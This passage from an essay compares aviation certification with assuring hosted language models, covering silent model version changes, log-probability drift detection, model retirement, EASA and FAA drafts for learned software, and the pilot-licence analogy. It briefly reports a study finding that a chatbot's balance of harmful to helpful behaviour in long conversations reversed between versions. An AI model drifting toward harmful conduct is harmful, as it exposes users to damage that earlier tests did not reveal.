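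The larger difficulty is that development assurance doesn't transfer to language models. Programmers write a relatively short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to a question. No weight corresponds to a requirement. A single question runs almost all of the program's arithmetic, so a test that exercises every statement is no evidence that the model will answer the next question properly. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, learned systems in general face the same obstacle, because certification requires developers to connect a system's behaviour to documented requirements, and high accuracy doesn't do this.

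### Versions that change or disappear

Acceptance also requires a version that stays fixed. Developers choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted language model can change while its name and web address stay the same.

All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer versioned model names, and five document a name that always refers to one fixed version, or snapshot. Many developers instead use a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. The name deepseek-chat referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. Only two providers publish a central list of the snapshots their general names currently refer to.

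Even a fixed name doesn't show that the safety tests were run on that model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers rent snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to showing this, since its Opus 4.7 card states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the card. This is a matter of choice more than of technology, since Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later check that nothing has changed. One researcher did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence.

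In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed changes in 189 hosted models by sending each one the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of batching, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside a model's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average rate was 0.86 changes per model per year, though it differed widely between providers. At that average, a pipeline with three such models could expect two or three changes a year.

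The providers have not confirmed these changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It is also so sensitive that some of the changes it detects may have no practical effect. Other changes clearly matter in practice. According to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the openly separate March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

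Providers also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An operator whose evidence covers a retired model has to gather evidence again for another one. Keeping an old version has a drawback too, because providers change models partly to block new attacks.

A change impact analysis helps little when a model is retrained. Retraining typically alters all the model's weights, and training on one subject can affect answers on others, so an operator can't safely keep any of the old test results and has to run all 3,000 trials again.

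An operator can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own servers with unchanging software. It has to host the model itself, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. The configuration would then be fixed, but the model would probably resist prompt injection less well than the best closed models.

### How aviation treats learned components

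Aviation authorities have been working on learned software for years, mainly for narrow tasks such as detecting other aircraft. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, configuration control and a link to the safety assessment. It also includes controls on how the developers collected, selected and labelled the training data. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to assure.

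Most of the documents are still drafts:

| Document | Subject | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them | Published |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), rule-based AI and advanced automation | Released for comment in June |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March; EASA has still to respond |
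| EASA's second rule proposal | Applying those requirements to each area of aviation | Not yet published |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Developing and certifying products that contain machine learning | Draft |

ED-324/ARP6983 is the closest counterpart to DO-178C for learned software. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards organisation, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027.

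Certification has continued in the meantime because EASA writes special conditions for individual projects. The agency's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

A traffic detector suits this approach because it has one function, its supplier can declare the weather and distances in which it works, and the same supplier controls the training data and the final weights. A company that rents a general language model has none of these advantages. For example, it can't show how the provider selected the training data. The programme of EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included language models, but as a research subject, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

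### The comparison with pilots

Defenders of language models can point out that pilots, like models, have no specification listing everything they might do or every condition under which they will do it correctly. An authority grants a pilot's licence after written examinations, a minimum number of flying hours and a practical test with an examiner. If sampled behaviour is enough to accept a pilot, it might be enough to accept a model that books hotels.

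The comparison does show that a closed specification isn't the only basis for trust. But a test is useful only if it predicts performance elsewhere. An examiner who has seen a candidate handle an engine failure at one airport can expect roughly the same at another, because aviation has a century of experience with how trained people fail. Pilot examiners never have to consider a failure like that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could no longer identify an anemometer once it had a weather tool. Newer models may have fewer such failures, but developers can't yet predict which small changes will cause them.

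A pilot's licence also belongs to one person, who has to pass further checks throughout a career, whereas a provider can put a different model behind the same name overnight. Every copy of a model has the same blind spots, so a second copy can't check the first the way a second pilot does in the cockpit.

Operators could reduce some of these differences by approving a model for one task and one set of tools, as airline pilots qualify for particular aircraft types. They could also repeat the tests on a schedule and after every change. For supervised work with reversible results, this approach is probably a better aim than defining a complete usage domain.

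But individual licences don't show that a crew will work well together. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its qualified crew dealt with a landing gear problem. Investigators concluded that the captain had not responded properly to the low fuel, and that the other two crew members had either not understood how serious it was or not made their concern clear to him. Airlines now train crews together in how to raise and respond to such warnings.
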